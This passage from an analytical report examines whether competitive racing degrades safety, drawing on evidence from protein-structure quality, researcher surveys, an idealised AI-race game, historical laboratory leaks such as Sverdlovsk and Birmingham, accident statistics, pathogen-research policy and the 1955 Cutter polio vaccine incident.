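Hill and Stein expected the most important proteins to receive the least careful work, because important proteins attract rivals. To test this, they needed to know how important each protein looked before anyone solved its structure. They couldn't use citations to the finished paper, since those depend on the paper's quality as well as the protein's importance.

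They instead predicted citations from facts scientists knew beforehand, such as a protein's type, its source organism, the gene that encodes it and the number of papers already written about it. They used a statistical method called LASSO to select the useful predictors from more than 4,000 candidates. Each protein's "potential" is its predicted rank for citations in the first three years. Human proteins and proteins that many papers had already discussed tend to rank highly. The predictions explain only about 18% of the variation in actual ranks.

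Hill and Stein also used the archive's dates to identify races. They counted a race if two teams solved the structure of the same or a very similar protein and the losing team deposited its structure before the winner's became public. Both teams must therefore have been working at the same time. The archive publishes every deposit within a year by default, so the count includes teams that gave up after depositing a structure but misses those that gave up earlier.

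The main comparison covers 16,215 structures from university and company laboratories, each the first of its kind. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential differed from those at the 10th percentile in three ways:

| Measure | Difference at high potential |
|---|---|
| Chance of a race | 3.8 percentage points higher, or about 60% above the 6% at low potential |
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | About two and a half months shorter, from a typical 1.8 years |
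| Quality index | About 0.7 standard deviations lower |

When Hill and Stein compared structures by the same lead scientist, the quality gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations, so it exists not only because careless scientists prefer important proteins. The difference in time shrank to about a month and a half, too little to distinguish from chance. The quality gap also appeared among structures published in the same journal, so the lower standards of particular journals don't explain it.

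### Separating haste from difficulty

The quality gap might also arise because important proteins are harder to solve. Larger proteins are usually harder, so Hill and Stein adjusted for each structure's weight, number of atoms and number of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. This reduced the gap by only about a tenth. But size doesn't fully capture difficulty, since a single amino acid can determine whether a protein forms good crystals.

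A better test compares ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded groups that aim to determine the structures of a wide variety of proteins so that other scientists can solve similar ones more easily. These groups care less about publishing first, and only 19% of their structures appear in a paper, against 83% of those from other laboratories. If important proteins have lower-quality structures only because they are harder to solve, quality should fall by the same amount in both kinds of laboratory as a protein's potential rises. Any additional fall in ordinary laboratories would be due to competition.

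From low-potential to high-potential proteins, quality fell by about 0.26 standard deviations in the structural-genomics groups and by about 0.65 in other laboratories. The difference, about 0.4 standard deviations, is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition. By that estimate, competition accounts for somewhat more than half of the decline in the other laboratories. The two kinds of laboratory did equally good work on the least important proteins, where few teams faced a rival.

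Structural-genomics groups spent slightly longer on important proteins than on others, while ordinary laboratories spent less time on them. Relative to the structural-genomics groups, ordinary laboratories sped up their important projects by more than four months.

Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a cautious estimate because structural-genomics groups publish some of their work and may also hurry a little. The estimate could also be too high. The comparison assumes that a difficult protein lowers quality equally in both kinds of laboratory, but structural-genomics groups mostly solved smaller proteins and listed about eight scientists per structure, compared with fewer than five elsewhere. If larger teams handle difficult proteins better, some of the 0.4 is due to team size rather than competition.

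The most direct comparison, between structures that were in a race and those that weren't, gives a weaker result. Structures in a race took about five months less, but their quality was only 0.018 standard deviations lower, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hill and Stein's explanation is that scientists respond to the competition they expect, which often differs from the competition they face. A team may hurry because it fears a rival that doesn't exist, or take its time because it hasn't heard of a real one. The direct comparison would then hide most of the effect.

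To get around this, they compared human proteins with those of other organisms. Human proteins are more attractive because of their medical uses, and were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. Scientists finished them about two months sooner, with quality about 0.2 standard deviations lower. This is evidence about competition only if nothing else lowers the quality for human proteins. Difficulty is an unlikely cause, since the human proteins were, if anything, slightly simpler.

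The archive therefore gives strong evidence that laboratories do worse work on the proteins they most want to solve, and good but less direct evidence that rivals are the main reason. If Hill and Stein are right that expected rivals matter most, talk of a race could make people less careful even where there is no race.

### What scientists say they would skip

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. They sent the survey to about 3,000 structural biologists and received 309 complete replies. They asked each biologist to imagine having preliminary results for a project. They told some, chosen at random, that another team was probably working on something very similar (a chance above 90%), and others that probably nobody was (a chance below 10%).

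Biologists with a likely rival expected to submit a paper after 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. The survey also listed six kinds of check and asked which ones the biologists would carry out before submitting. "Yes" counted as 1 point, "maybe" as half a point and "no" as 0. A likely rival lowered the average score by 3.4%.

| Check before submitting | Clear drop with a likely rival? |
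|---|---|
| Run additional supporting experiments | Yes |
| Proofread the manuscript thoroughly | Yes |
| Repeat the main experiments | No |
| Review the computer code | No |
| Review the analysis | No |
| Review earlier research thoroughly | No |

"No" means that Hill and Stein couldn't distinguish the change from chance, although the score for repeating the main experiments also fell.

Biologists facing a likely rival thus planned to spend about a third less time but to do only about 3% fewer checks. They may have expected to save the rest of the time by working longer hours or putting other projects aside, which wouldn't make the work worse. They may also have planned to do the same checks less thoroughly, or been reluctant to admit that they would skip any. The survey results don't show which of these explanations are correct.

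The results were similar in other fields. The full survey went to nearly 100,000 researchers, including some in nine other fields such as immunology, optics and social psychology. About 9% sent usable replies, and 8,237 people answered all the experimental questions. In every field, researchers planned less time for a project when a rival was likely. The score for checks also fell in ten of the eleven groups, and clearly in nine. Structural biologists differed mainly in how strongly they expected important projects to attract rivals, so a project's importance probably reduces quality less in other fields.

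### The cost of doing the work again

Poor protein structures can slow later research. Designing a drug to fit a protein generally requires a structure with a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better and an R-free of 0.25 or lower. About 35% of first structures from ordinary laboratories fail the resolution requirement, and about 45% fail the R-free requirement. Hill and Stein found that fewer drugs target proteins whose structures fail these requirements.

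Other scientists eventually improve the structures, and the best later version of each protein closes about three-quarters of the quality gap between the original structures and what structural-genomics groups would have achieved. On average, this version appears 4.1 years after the first. Improving a structure usually means growing new crystals and starting again, so the second team repeats work that the first could have finished with a little more time.

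Hill and Stein estimated the cost of this repetition since 1971 by multiplying the number of repeated structures by the cost of each:

| Repeats counted | Number | At $80,000 each | At $120,000 each | At $160,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All repeats | 54,816 | $4.4 billion | $6.6 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Only clear improvements made outside a race | 18,963 | $1.5 billion | $2.3 billion | $3.0 billion |

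The full range is therefore $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion. Hill and Stein present the range as an order-of-magnitude estimate and consider it conservative because it leaves out the cost of waiting years for a good structure. But they attribute every repeat they count to racing, and scientists may solve a protein again for other reasons, such as to see how a drug attaches to it. The higher estimates also include repeats that improved nothing.

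Scientists can correct a poor protein structure later because it does little harm in the meantime, but an escaped virus would spread during that time. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses also compete to publish, but the archive contains no information about gloves, air filters or spills. A scientist who skips a supporting experiment might still follow every rule about infection, because breaking those rules would put their own health at risk.

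Structural biologists once had a custom that if a team announced it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left it to finish the structure. Teams still competed to grow the crystals, an uncertain step at which several teams are more likely to succeed than one. The competition ended before the later stage, when patience improves the result. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarce. Some journals have since reduced the reward for publishing first. *eLife* and *PLOS Biology*, for example, promise not to reject a paper because a rival has recently published the same finding.

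### A guessing game with and without a rival

An experiment can give people the same task with and without a rival, so that differences in difficulty can't explain differences in the results. *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) did this with 260 students at Arizona State University. The journal approved the hypotheses and methods before Tiokhin and Derex collected the data, so they couldn't choose hypotheses to fit the results.

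Each student saw a grid of 25 black tiles, each hiding either yellow or blue, and had to guess which colour was more common. Clicking a tile revealed its colour but took at least a second. A correct guess earned 15 cents and a wrong one cost 15 cents. The student then moved on to the next grid. Students without a rival played for 20 minutes, so they already had some reason to hurry.

The other students competed against the recorded results of an earlier player who had played alone. If the earlier player had guessed correctly in less time, the student got nothing for that grid, whether their own guess was right or wrong.

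Students with a rival revealed 3.7 fewer tiles before guessing (95% interval 2.4 to 5.0) and were 7 percentage points less likely to guess correctly (3 to 11). Neither the difficulty of the grids nor the order in which colours appeared was random, so the rival is the only plausible cause.

Tiokhin and Derex also tested whether competition makes people work harder, which would let them finish sooner without losing accuracy. Half of the students in each group had to solve an arithmetic problem before revealing each tile. There was no evidence that having a rival made them calculate faster. Those with a rival also revealed about three fewer tiles and were 7 points less accurate than those without one. Earlier experiments had found that competition makes people do arithmetic faster, but their participants usually had no other way to win. In this experiment, students could also guess sooner, which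 may have been easier than calculating faster.

In this game, the best reply to a rival is sometimes to wait. A patient opponent is usually right, so a player does best by guessing slightly sooner. An opponent who guesses after only a few tiles is often wrong, and a wrong guess leaves the money available, so a player does best by revealing many tiles and taking the point when the opponent fails. A careful company could benefit from a careless rival's failure in the same way, but only if the failure doesn't also harm the careful company or end the competition.

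The students' opponents couldn't respond to them, so the experiment doesn't show whether two people would make each other increasingly hasty. Wrong guesses also cost only a few cents and hurt nobody else. People might stay more cautious if a mistake could injure someone.

Experiments with similar tasks had similar results. In *Rivals in the dark*, people could gather information about uncertain options before choosing one, and competition drastically reduced how much they gathered. In *Decisions from experience: competitive search and choice in kind and wicked environments*, 277 participants played a game of this type. They drew an average of 14 samples when alone but only 4 under competitive pressure, and they made worse choices overall when competing. A brief search can still make sense for the individual, because a competitor may take the better option during a longer search.

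### A race between two imaginary companies

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested safety decisions more directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Han had earlier helped build the model in which developers imitate whoever earns most. In the experiment, people recruited online played companies racing for technological supremacy. The main analysis covers 338 participants, who played in pairs.

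In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more in the round itself:

| Player's choice | Earnings if rival plays Safe | Earnings if rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

These sums were small compared with the prize of 100 units, worth £2, for the player with the most steps at the end. Players who tied shared the prize. Every game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

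The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of a setback. A player who lost the race did not face this risk.

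Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, recording them publicly before collecting the data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by an earlier choice between gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

Both predictions failed. From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played. The identical rates are surprising because a player who calculated carefully should have responded to the difference in risk. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed four simple strategies. Among these, always playing Unsafe is a Nash equilibrium when the maximum risk is 60%. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to start with Safe and then copy the rival, so two players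 who do this choose Safe in every round.

Players chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time, when the maximum risk was 10%. But the researchers added this group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 43% in the group facing a maximum risk of 90% and 23% in the group facing 60%. After adjusting for nationality and other characteristics, the researchers found no clear difference in how often the three groups chose Unsafe.

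### How players responded to each other

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In their fullest analysis, a rival's Unsafe move made the odds of an Unsafe reply about 1.8 times as high (coefficient 0.607). A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time. These estimates apply to players who had just played Safe themselves and were at an average position in the race.

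The effect was smaller in the type of analysis the researchers had originally planned, which accounts for some pairs being generally more inclined to play Unsafe than others. The coefficient was 0.282, or odds about 1.3 times as high, narrowly missing the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Part of the larger figure may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs rather than direct imitation. The researchers also caution that each move depends on the whole history of the game, so neither figure isolates the effect of a single Unsafe move.

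The evidence about falling behind is more mixed. Adding up the coefficients from the fullest analysis gives the effect of each extra step of lead on the odds of playing Unsafe:

| Choices in the previous round | Change in odds per extra step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | 26% lower |
| Only the rival played Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Only the player played Unsafe | 19% higher |
| Both played Unsafe | 23% higher |

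Only the first of these results has its own statistical test. It is barely significant with an adjustment for each player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant without one (p = 0.113). A player who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both had played Safe, but not after a round in which both had played Unsafe. This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The result also differs from the prediction of Stafford and colleagues. In their model, a capable laggard takes the most risk, but that laggard faces a hostile state rather than a stranger competing for £2.

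Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how often people would have chosen Unsafe without one. Some probably would have, because Unsafe earned more in every round. The setback also harmed only the player who caused it, so the results don't show how people would respond to a shared hazard.

Other experiments fill part of this gap. Fernández Domingos and Han summarise research showing that contestants take greater risks when doing so improves their rank, when they are unlikely to win or when most of the reward goes to the winner. The size of the effect depends on factors such as the rules, the players' current positions and whether they won earlier rounds. These experiments support the idea that competition changes how people treat risk, but most involve a single gamble or task instead of a long project in which danger accumulates.

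### What role-play can add

Role-play exercises include circumstances that a simple game leaves out. In Intelligence Rising, participants act as leaders of AI companies and governments. They can negotiate, keep secrets and misjudge each other, while players in the simple game could only choose Safe or Unsafe. Such exercises can reveal strategies a modeller hadn't considered, or show how an agreement to slow down might collapse because each side doubts the other is keeping it.

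The AI race game can't measure how much racing raises the risk of an accident, because its designers and facilitators decide what happens when a company neglects safety. If reckless companies usually cause a catastrophe in the game, that may only reflect what the designers already believed. Participants also know the game is about an AI race, which may encourage them to behave as they think racers would, and they don't lose a company or a career if they are wrong. Running the same scenario many times, with some groups facing a rival and others not, would give better evidence about how competition affects their decisions. Estimating the chance that those decisions lead to an accident would still require data from real projects.

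## Laboratory leaks and the pressures behind them

Laboratories and factories that handle dangerous microbes have had accidents, some of them fatal. A leak occurs when a microbe escapes from such a building through the air, in waste or in an infected worker. Investigators have often worked out what failed, but they have less often established why the people in charge let it fail, which is what readers need to know to judge whether racing contributed.

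### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax, a bacterial disease that mainly affects livestock and does not pass from person to person. The bacterium forms hardy spores, and people who inhale them usually die unless treated early. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies blamed Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city.

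The Soviet Union set up an anthrax production plant at Compound 19 after the Second World War, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* by Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026). Officials there later told Russian journalists that they had been developing a better vaccine in 1979 and knew of no escape. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the civilian arm of the Soviet weapons programme, wrote in the memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the plant was making dried anthrax for weapons.

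An American and Russian team went to the city in 1992 and 1993 to find the source. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, rebuilt the list of victims from other evidence. They used a government list of 68 dead whose families were due compensation, interviews with relatives, gravestones and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. This gave them 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. They then traced the spores in four steps:

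1. They mapped where 66 of the 77 patients, those whose home and workplace they knew, had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Sixty fell within a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.
2. They looked for patients who normally lived and worked elsewhere. Five of these had attended army reserve classes at the base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April, so the reservists could not have inhaled the spores there any earlier.
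3. They followed the strip into the countryside. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 km away.
4. They checked the line against wind records from the city's airport. Between the first class and the first illness, the wind blew along it only on 2 April.

A standard calculation of how wind spreads a cloud produced the same long, narrow shape. It also suggested that only between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had been released.

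The figure of 66 deaths is the best supported, because almost all of the victims are named. In 1988 Soviet doctors reported 64 deaths among 96 cases. Dhawan and colleagues also cite witness accounts of about 105 deaths and an article giving a figure as high as a thousand. Some victims may be uncounted because hospital records are missing, but Meselson and colleagues thought the compensation list covered most or all of the dead.

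The cause of the release is less certain. In the usual account, which Dhawan and colleagues repeat, someone removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, nobody replaced it and the machines ran for several hours. Workers had already complained about clogged filters and neglected maintenance. The best-known version comes from Alibek, who did not work at Sverdlovsk and heard the story from others. Alibek also dated the mistake to a Friday in late March, but the evidence points to a release on Monday 2 April. A missing filter would explain a release of this kind, but Meselson and colleagues still considered the cause unknown in 1994.

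### A rival that had already stopped

The plant was part of an arms race, but by 1979 only the Soviet Union was still competing. According to Infection Control Today, President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own for decades. It did so despite signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and in 1974 it created Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian network that came to employ at least 30,000 people.

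Alibek wrote that Soviet officials did not believe Nixon and assumed the Americans had merely hidden their work. If so, the Soviet programme was partly a response to a competitor that no longer existed. Hill and Stein suspected that structural biologists also responded to the rivals they expected rather than the ones they had. But one official's memoir is weak evidence of what Soviet leaders believed, and they may have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did.

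The supposed race better explains why a city of 1.2 million people had an anthrax plant, and so was exposed to a leak, than why the plant lacked a filter. Nobody has shown that the staff neglected the filter to keep up with the United States, and in Alibek's account the shift supervisor was hurrying to get home.

Military secrecy then made the accident worse. Senior officers learned of the release but, according to Dhawan and colleagues, did not tell the city's officials. Doctors identified anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the release, and the authorities warned residents about uninspected meat and sick animals. Medical teams gave antibiotics to patients' households, though most of the people at risk had been downwind.

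An early warning could have saved lives because the disease often took more than a week to appear. In Meselson and colleagues' case list, at least 27 of the 66 people who died did not fall ill until 12 April or later. Antibiotics can prevent inhaled spores from causing illness if people take them soon enough. Secrecy also kept other laboratories from learning from the accident, since independent investigators did not reach the city for 13 years.

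### A closing date in Birmingham

Smallpox had disappeared from nature by the summer of 1978, but several laboratories still kept the virus. Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, worked on the floor above one of them. She fell ill in August and died in September, and is the last person known to have died of smallpox. Her mother also caught the disease but recovered.

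The World Health Organization (WHO) wanted as few laboratories as possible to hold the smallpox virus, and the one in Birmingham was due to close at the end of the year. The official inquiry, led by the microbiologist R. A. Shooter, found that the laboratory had increased its work as its head, Henry Bedson, tried to finish before the closure. The rooms used for this work did not meet WHO standards.

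This schedule pressure came from a safety measure rather than a rival. Closing the laboratory would have ended the danger, but announcing the closing date in advance gave the staff a reason to handle more virus before then.

Nobody has settled how the virus reached Parker, so it is unclear whether the hurry caused her infection. Shooter's inquiry thought the virus had probably travelled up a service duct. When safety inspectors prosecuted the university in 1979, the defence disputed this route, and the magistrates found the university not guilty. The building may have been dangerous even without a deadline. In 1966 another photographer at the same medical school had caught a milder form of smallpox, and investigators later suspected that the virus had come from the laboratory. More work with the virus in 1978 meant more chances for it to escape, but poor containment could have led to an infection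 even if the work had gone at an ordinary pace.

### Leaks with little sign of a race

The SARS epidemic of 2003 ended in July of that year. Over the next nine months, workers at laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught the virus. Dhawan and colleagues reviewed the investigations into these infections and into two leaks from sites that made animal vaccines:

| Leak | Immediate cause | Consequences |
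|---|---|---|
| Singapore, August 2003 | SARS virus had contaminated a student's samples of West Nile virus | 1 person infected; 25 contacts in home quarantine |
| Taipei, December 2003 | A researcher cleaned up leaking waste without proper protection | 1 person infected; at least 74 contacts in quarantine |
| Beijing, February to April 2004 | A student failed to inactivate a virus sample fully; the cause of other infections is unclear | 11 people infected, 1 of whom died; 747 in quarantine |
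| Pirbright, England, 2007 | A damaged drain leaked foot-and-mouth virus, which infects livestock | 278 animals infected, 1,578 culled; losses of about £200 million |
| Lanzhou, China, 2019 | Expired disinfectant left live brucella bacteria in a factory's waste gas | 10,528 people tested positive out of 68,571; no reported deaths |

In Singapore, investigators found poor records, defective equipment and a student with too little training. The Beijing laboratory relied on an inactivating solution that nobody had verified. One of its infected students did not work with SARS. She passed the virus to her mother, who died, and to a nurse, who infected five more people.

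The Taipei infection is the only one of the three with clear evidence of haste. The researcher found the leaking bag shortly before leaving for a conference in Singapore and disinfected the spill badly because he was in a hurry. WHO investigators also found that staff worked shifts of 12 to 14 hours. Scientists in many countries were then competing to understand the new virus, which might explain the long hours. But the investigation traced the researcher's haste to his trip, not to competition with another laboratory.

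From late July to August 2019, a state-owned factory in Lanzhou that made brucella vaccine for livestock released contaminated gas, which drifted over a veterinary research institute and the surrounding neighbourhoods. Brucellosis causes fever and can become chronic, but it seldom kills. Doctors did not detect the first cases until November. No published evidence connects the factory's use of old disinfectant to a competitor, although competition can pressure a company to save money in this way. Replacing the disinfectant would hardly have delayed production.

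The Pirbright leak involved even less hurry. Divided responsibility and postponed repairs were enough to cause it without a race. A vaccine company and a government-backed institute shared the site, and each blamed the other for the leak. Managers had long known about the damaged pipes but had not repaired them.

Rivalry may have contributed to the return of an old influenza virus in 1977. A strain of H1N1 closely related to viruses from 1949 and 1950 appeared in China and the Soviet Union and then spread around the world. It had changed so little that it had probably been frozen in the intervening years. Dhawan and colleagues think it plausible that a Chinese or Soviet vaccine facility revived it in response to the American swine flu programme of 1976. That would be another case of one country's programme increasing exposure in another, but nobody has identified the facility or its reasons.

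### What the counts leave out

Counts of laboratory accidents could show more than case histories, but existing counts are incomplete. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) lists 309 infections among laboratory workers and students, eight of them fatal, and 16 pathogen escapes, all found by searching journals, databases and news reports. Mistakes in procedure, such as wearing the wrong protective equipment, caused 69% of the infections. Reports covering 2000 to 2024 describe at least 712 infections.

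Dhawan and colleagues counted 70 escapes from 1901 to 2024. Of these, 56 infected people in the community and 29 caused deaths.

These are counts of reports, and some countries report much more than others. North America accounts for 79% of the infections that Blacksell and colleagues found, which probably reflects where people publish more than where laboratories are dangerous. Half of all the infections were with a single type of salmonella, largely because of one American outbreak among students and clinical laboratory staff. The counts omit infections even from famous accidents. Blacksell and colleagues list two laboratory infections with SARS in China, while Dhawan and colleagues describe four at the Beijing laboratory alone.

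Many accidents never reach a database because the people involved don't report them. *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* surveyed 53 technicians at a Brazilian research institute. Of the 33 who had had an accident, only 19 reported it. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a later attempt at a catalogue, describes every earlier list as incomplete, partly because the underlying case studies depend on self-reporting.

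An accident rate also requires a measure of exposure, which is often missing. Laboratories that handle pathogens work at four biosafety levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* counted 38 level 4 laboratories around 2010 but gave only a rough figure of several thousand for level 3. The United States alone had 1,362 level 3 laboratories in 2008.

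Canada comes closer to a usable rate because it licenses laboratories and requires them to report exposures. An exposure incident means that somebody may have come into contact with a microbe or toxin, whether or not they fell ill. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues counted 71 confirmed incidents in 2024 among 1,052 active licences, or 67.5 per 1,000 (*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, 2025). These incidents involved 132 people and led to one confirmed infection and two suspected ones. Tran, Abalos and colleagues found that 96.6% of the 1,058 people affected between 2016 and 2024 were not infected (*Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, 2026).

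The Canadian figures also allow a comparison between sectors:

| Sector | Average yearly incidents per 1,000 licences, 2016–2023 |
|---|---|
| Public health | 165.3 |
| Academic | 106.9 |
| Hospital | 106.5 |
| Private business | 11.5 |

Businesses had about a ninth of the academic incident rate, but this doesn't show that commercial competition makes laboratories safer. A licence can cover one small room or a large institute, and hospitals handle samples from patients before anyone knows what is in them. Businesses may also report fewer of their incidents. Comparing sectors also doesn't separate laboratories with rivals from those without, because university scientists often race to publish and a company may have no competitors.

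The recorded causes don't identify racing either. In 2024, laboratories cited "human factors" in 62% of the incidents. This category includes both deliberate violations, such as cutting corners, and honest mistakes. It doesn't show whether the person was hurrying or who they were hurrying for.

A fair comparison would therefore need laboratories doing similar work with similar microbes, some with a competitor and some without, that all report accidents equally thoroughly. A regulator could collect comparable data by asking each licensed laboratory whether another team was pursuing the same result. Until then, accident counts cannot be used to tell whether racing has a large effect, a small one or none.

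### Two teams and one flu virus

Competition among pathogen researchers is easiest to see in the H5N1 bird flu experiments that led to Lipsitch and Fouchier's dispute over accident estimates. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic and which mutations to look for in nature.

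The teams had reason to compete, since the first to publish such a result would get much of the credit. One sent its paper to *Science* and the other to *Nature*. Their work also increased exposure, because two laboratories now each held a virus they had not held before. But virologists learned something different from each result, since Fouchier's team altered a bird virus, while Kawaoka's combined a bird flu gene with a human flu virus.

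There is no public evidence that either team weakened its containment to finish first, and neither set of experiments is known to have caused an infection. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because two projects are far too few to reveal a small risk and laboratories seldom publish their near misses.

The teams also showed that rivals can stop together. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this type of research, which eventually lasted a year. As long as all of them kept to the agreement, nobody could gain a lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can also pace if each expects the other to. But the two teams had already finished the experiments that mattered most for credit, so they gave up less by pausing than they would have a year earlier. Governments and other scientists were also putting strong pressure on them.

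### The origin of Covid-19

Scientists still disagree about whether the virus that causes Covid-19 first infected people through animals or through a laboratory accident. Dhawan and colleagues report that a WHO advisory group on the origins of new pathogens considers natural spread from animals the best-supported explanation. The group could not exclude a laboratory accident because it did not receive all the information it had asked for. By early 2025 some American intelligence agencies favoured a laboratory origin, including the FBI and, with low confidence, the Department of Energy and the CIA.

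The evidence on both sides is circumstantial. The first known cluster of cases was in Wuhan, a city with two major coronavirus research facilities, and several early patients had no known contact with the Huanan seafood market. But investigators found traces of the virus at the market, including at stalls that sold wild animals. These traces could have come from infected animals or infected shoppers. Nobody has found an animal that carried the virus to people.

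No public evidence links the Covid-19 pandemic to competitive racing. Even proof that it began with a laboratory accident would not show that competition with a rival had affected the laboratory's safety. Covid-19 therefore can't be used as an example for or against the claim that racing raises accident risk.

### Current rules on risky pathogen research

The United States Government (2026) issued a policy on 20 July that replaces its rules for the most dangerous experiments and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers work that could seriously harm society and is likely to give a microbe or toxin at least one of seven properties, such as spreading more easily, infecting new hosts or resisting treatment. Recreating an extinct pathogen also counts. Unlike earlier policies, which relied on lists of particular microbes, this one can apply to any microbe.

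An independent body must review any project that might produce one of these results before a federal agency decides whether to fund it. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal grants for up to five years.

Every team that wants federal money must pass this external review, but laboratories without federal funding, including foreign ones with other sponsors, don't have to. If one country bans the research while teams elsewhere can still be rewarded for it, the work may move to places with weaker oversight. The policy calls for such research to end worldwide, but the US government acknowledges that stopping all of it even at home would need new legislation.

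An ordinary review should take up to 90 days, but officials can ask for one within 30 days if the benefits exceed the risks and the work either responds to a declared emergency or is "critical to national security". A government that believed it was trailing a hostile state could use the national security exception. Reviewers would then have less time in the situation where racing is most likely to distort judgement.

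Scientists disagree about whether the policy restricts the right research. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control, warned that the policy could be too lax or too strict. It also reports that about half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research.

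Much of the system is not yet working. Funding agencies had until mid-November to explain how they would apply the policy. Later that month, according to Harvard Medical School, guidance was still pending from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Research that NIH had already identified as possibly dangerous remained on hold.

A separate draft policy from NIH (2026) could improve records of laboratory accidents. NIH's main biosafety rules currently apply to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, and the draft would extend them to natural pathogens. Institutions would have to use a standard form to report every confirmed or possible laboratory infection, every release that could endanger the community and every incident at biosafety levels 3 and 4. Public comment closed on 19 October, and NIH has not yet issued a final version.

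## Vaccines made in a hurry: polio in 1955 and Covid-19 in 2020–21

If a vaccine factory fails to kill the virus in its vaccine, doctors inject live virus into healthy people, whereas a virus that leaks from a laboratory may infect nobody. Epidemics also put vaccine makers under severe pressure to work quickly, because each month of delay means more deaths. Manufacturers hurried in both 1955 and 2020, with very different results.

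### A licence within hours

Most polio infections pass unnoticed, but a few cause paralysis or death. The American scientist Jonas Salk developed a vaccine from poliovirus treated with formaldehyde so that it could no longer infect anyone. In 1954 a charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, tested the vaccine on about half a million children. According to *‘Injections-While-You-Dance’*, a history of the vaccine's promotion in Britain, researchers announced on 12 April 1955 that the vaccine worked, and the US government licensed it within hours.

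The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) explains how this was possible. The agency, which regulated vaccines, wanted doses ready for the summer. Manufacturers had been sending it samples and production records since January, so it could license six companies on 12 April and release 13 lots, or batches, by the end of the next day.

During the trial, the manufacturer's, Salk's and the government's laboratories each tested every batch. After licensing, officials released most batches based on the manufacturer's records, which was normal for vaccines. The government laboratory completed cell-culture tests for live virus on about half the batches and monkey tests on only six.

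On 25 and 26 April, doctors reported polio in children who had recently received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a Californian company. Cutter recalled its vaccine on 27 April. Ten days later the Surgeon General recommended suspending all polio vaccination while scientists inspected the manufacturers one by one.

By late May, the Public Health Service knew of 59 paralytic cases among about 409,000 people who had received Cutter's vaccine, or 14 per 100,000. The rate for the other manufacturers' vaccines was 0.4 per 100,000. In 43 of the 55 Cutter cases with complete records, paralysis began in the injected limb.

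Later counts are higher. Dhawan and colleagues report that about 120,000 doses contained live virus, and that 164 people were severely paralysed and ten died. Some victims were relatives and neighbours who caught the virus from vaccinated children. Nathanson and Langmuir (1963), in *The Cutter Incident*, attributed more than 250 cases of polio to the vaccine. Estimates of the milder infections vary more. An online history, also called *The Cutter Incident*, gives 40,000, while *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a review of public distrust of vaccines, gives 70,000. Both put the number of children left paralysed or disabled at about 200.

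### Why live virus survived

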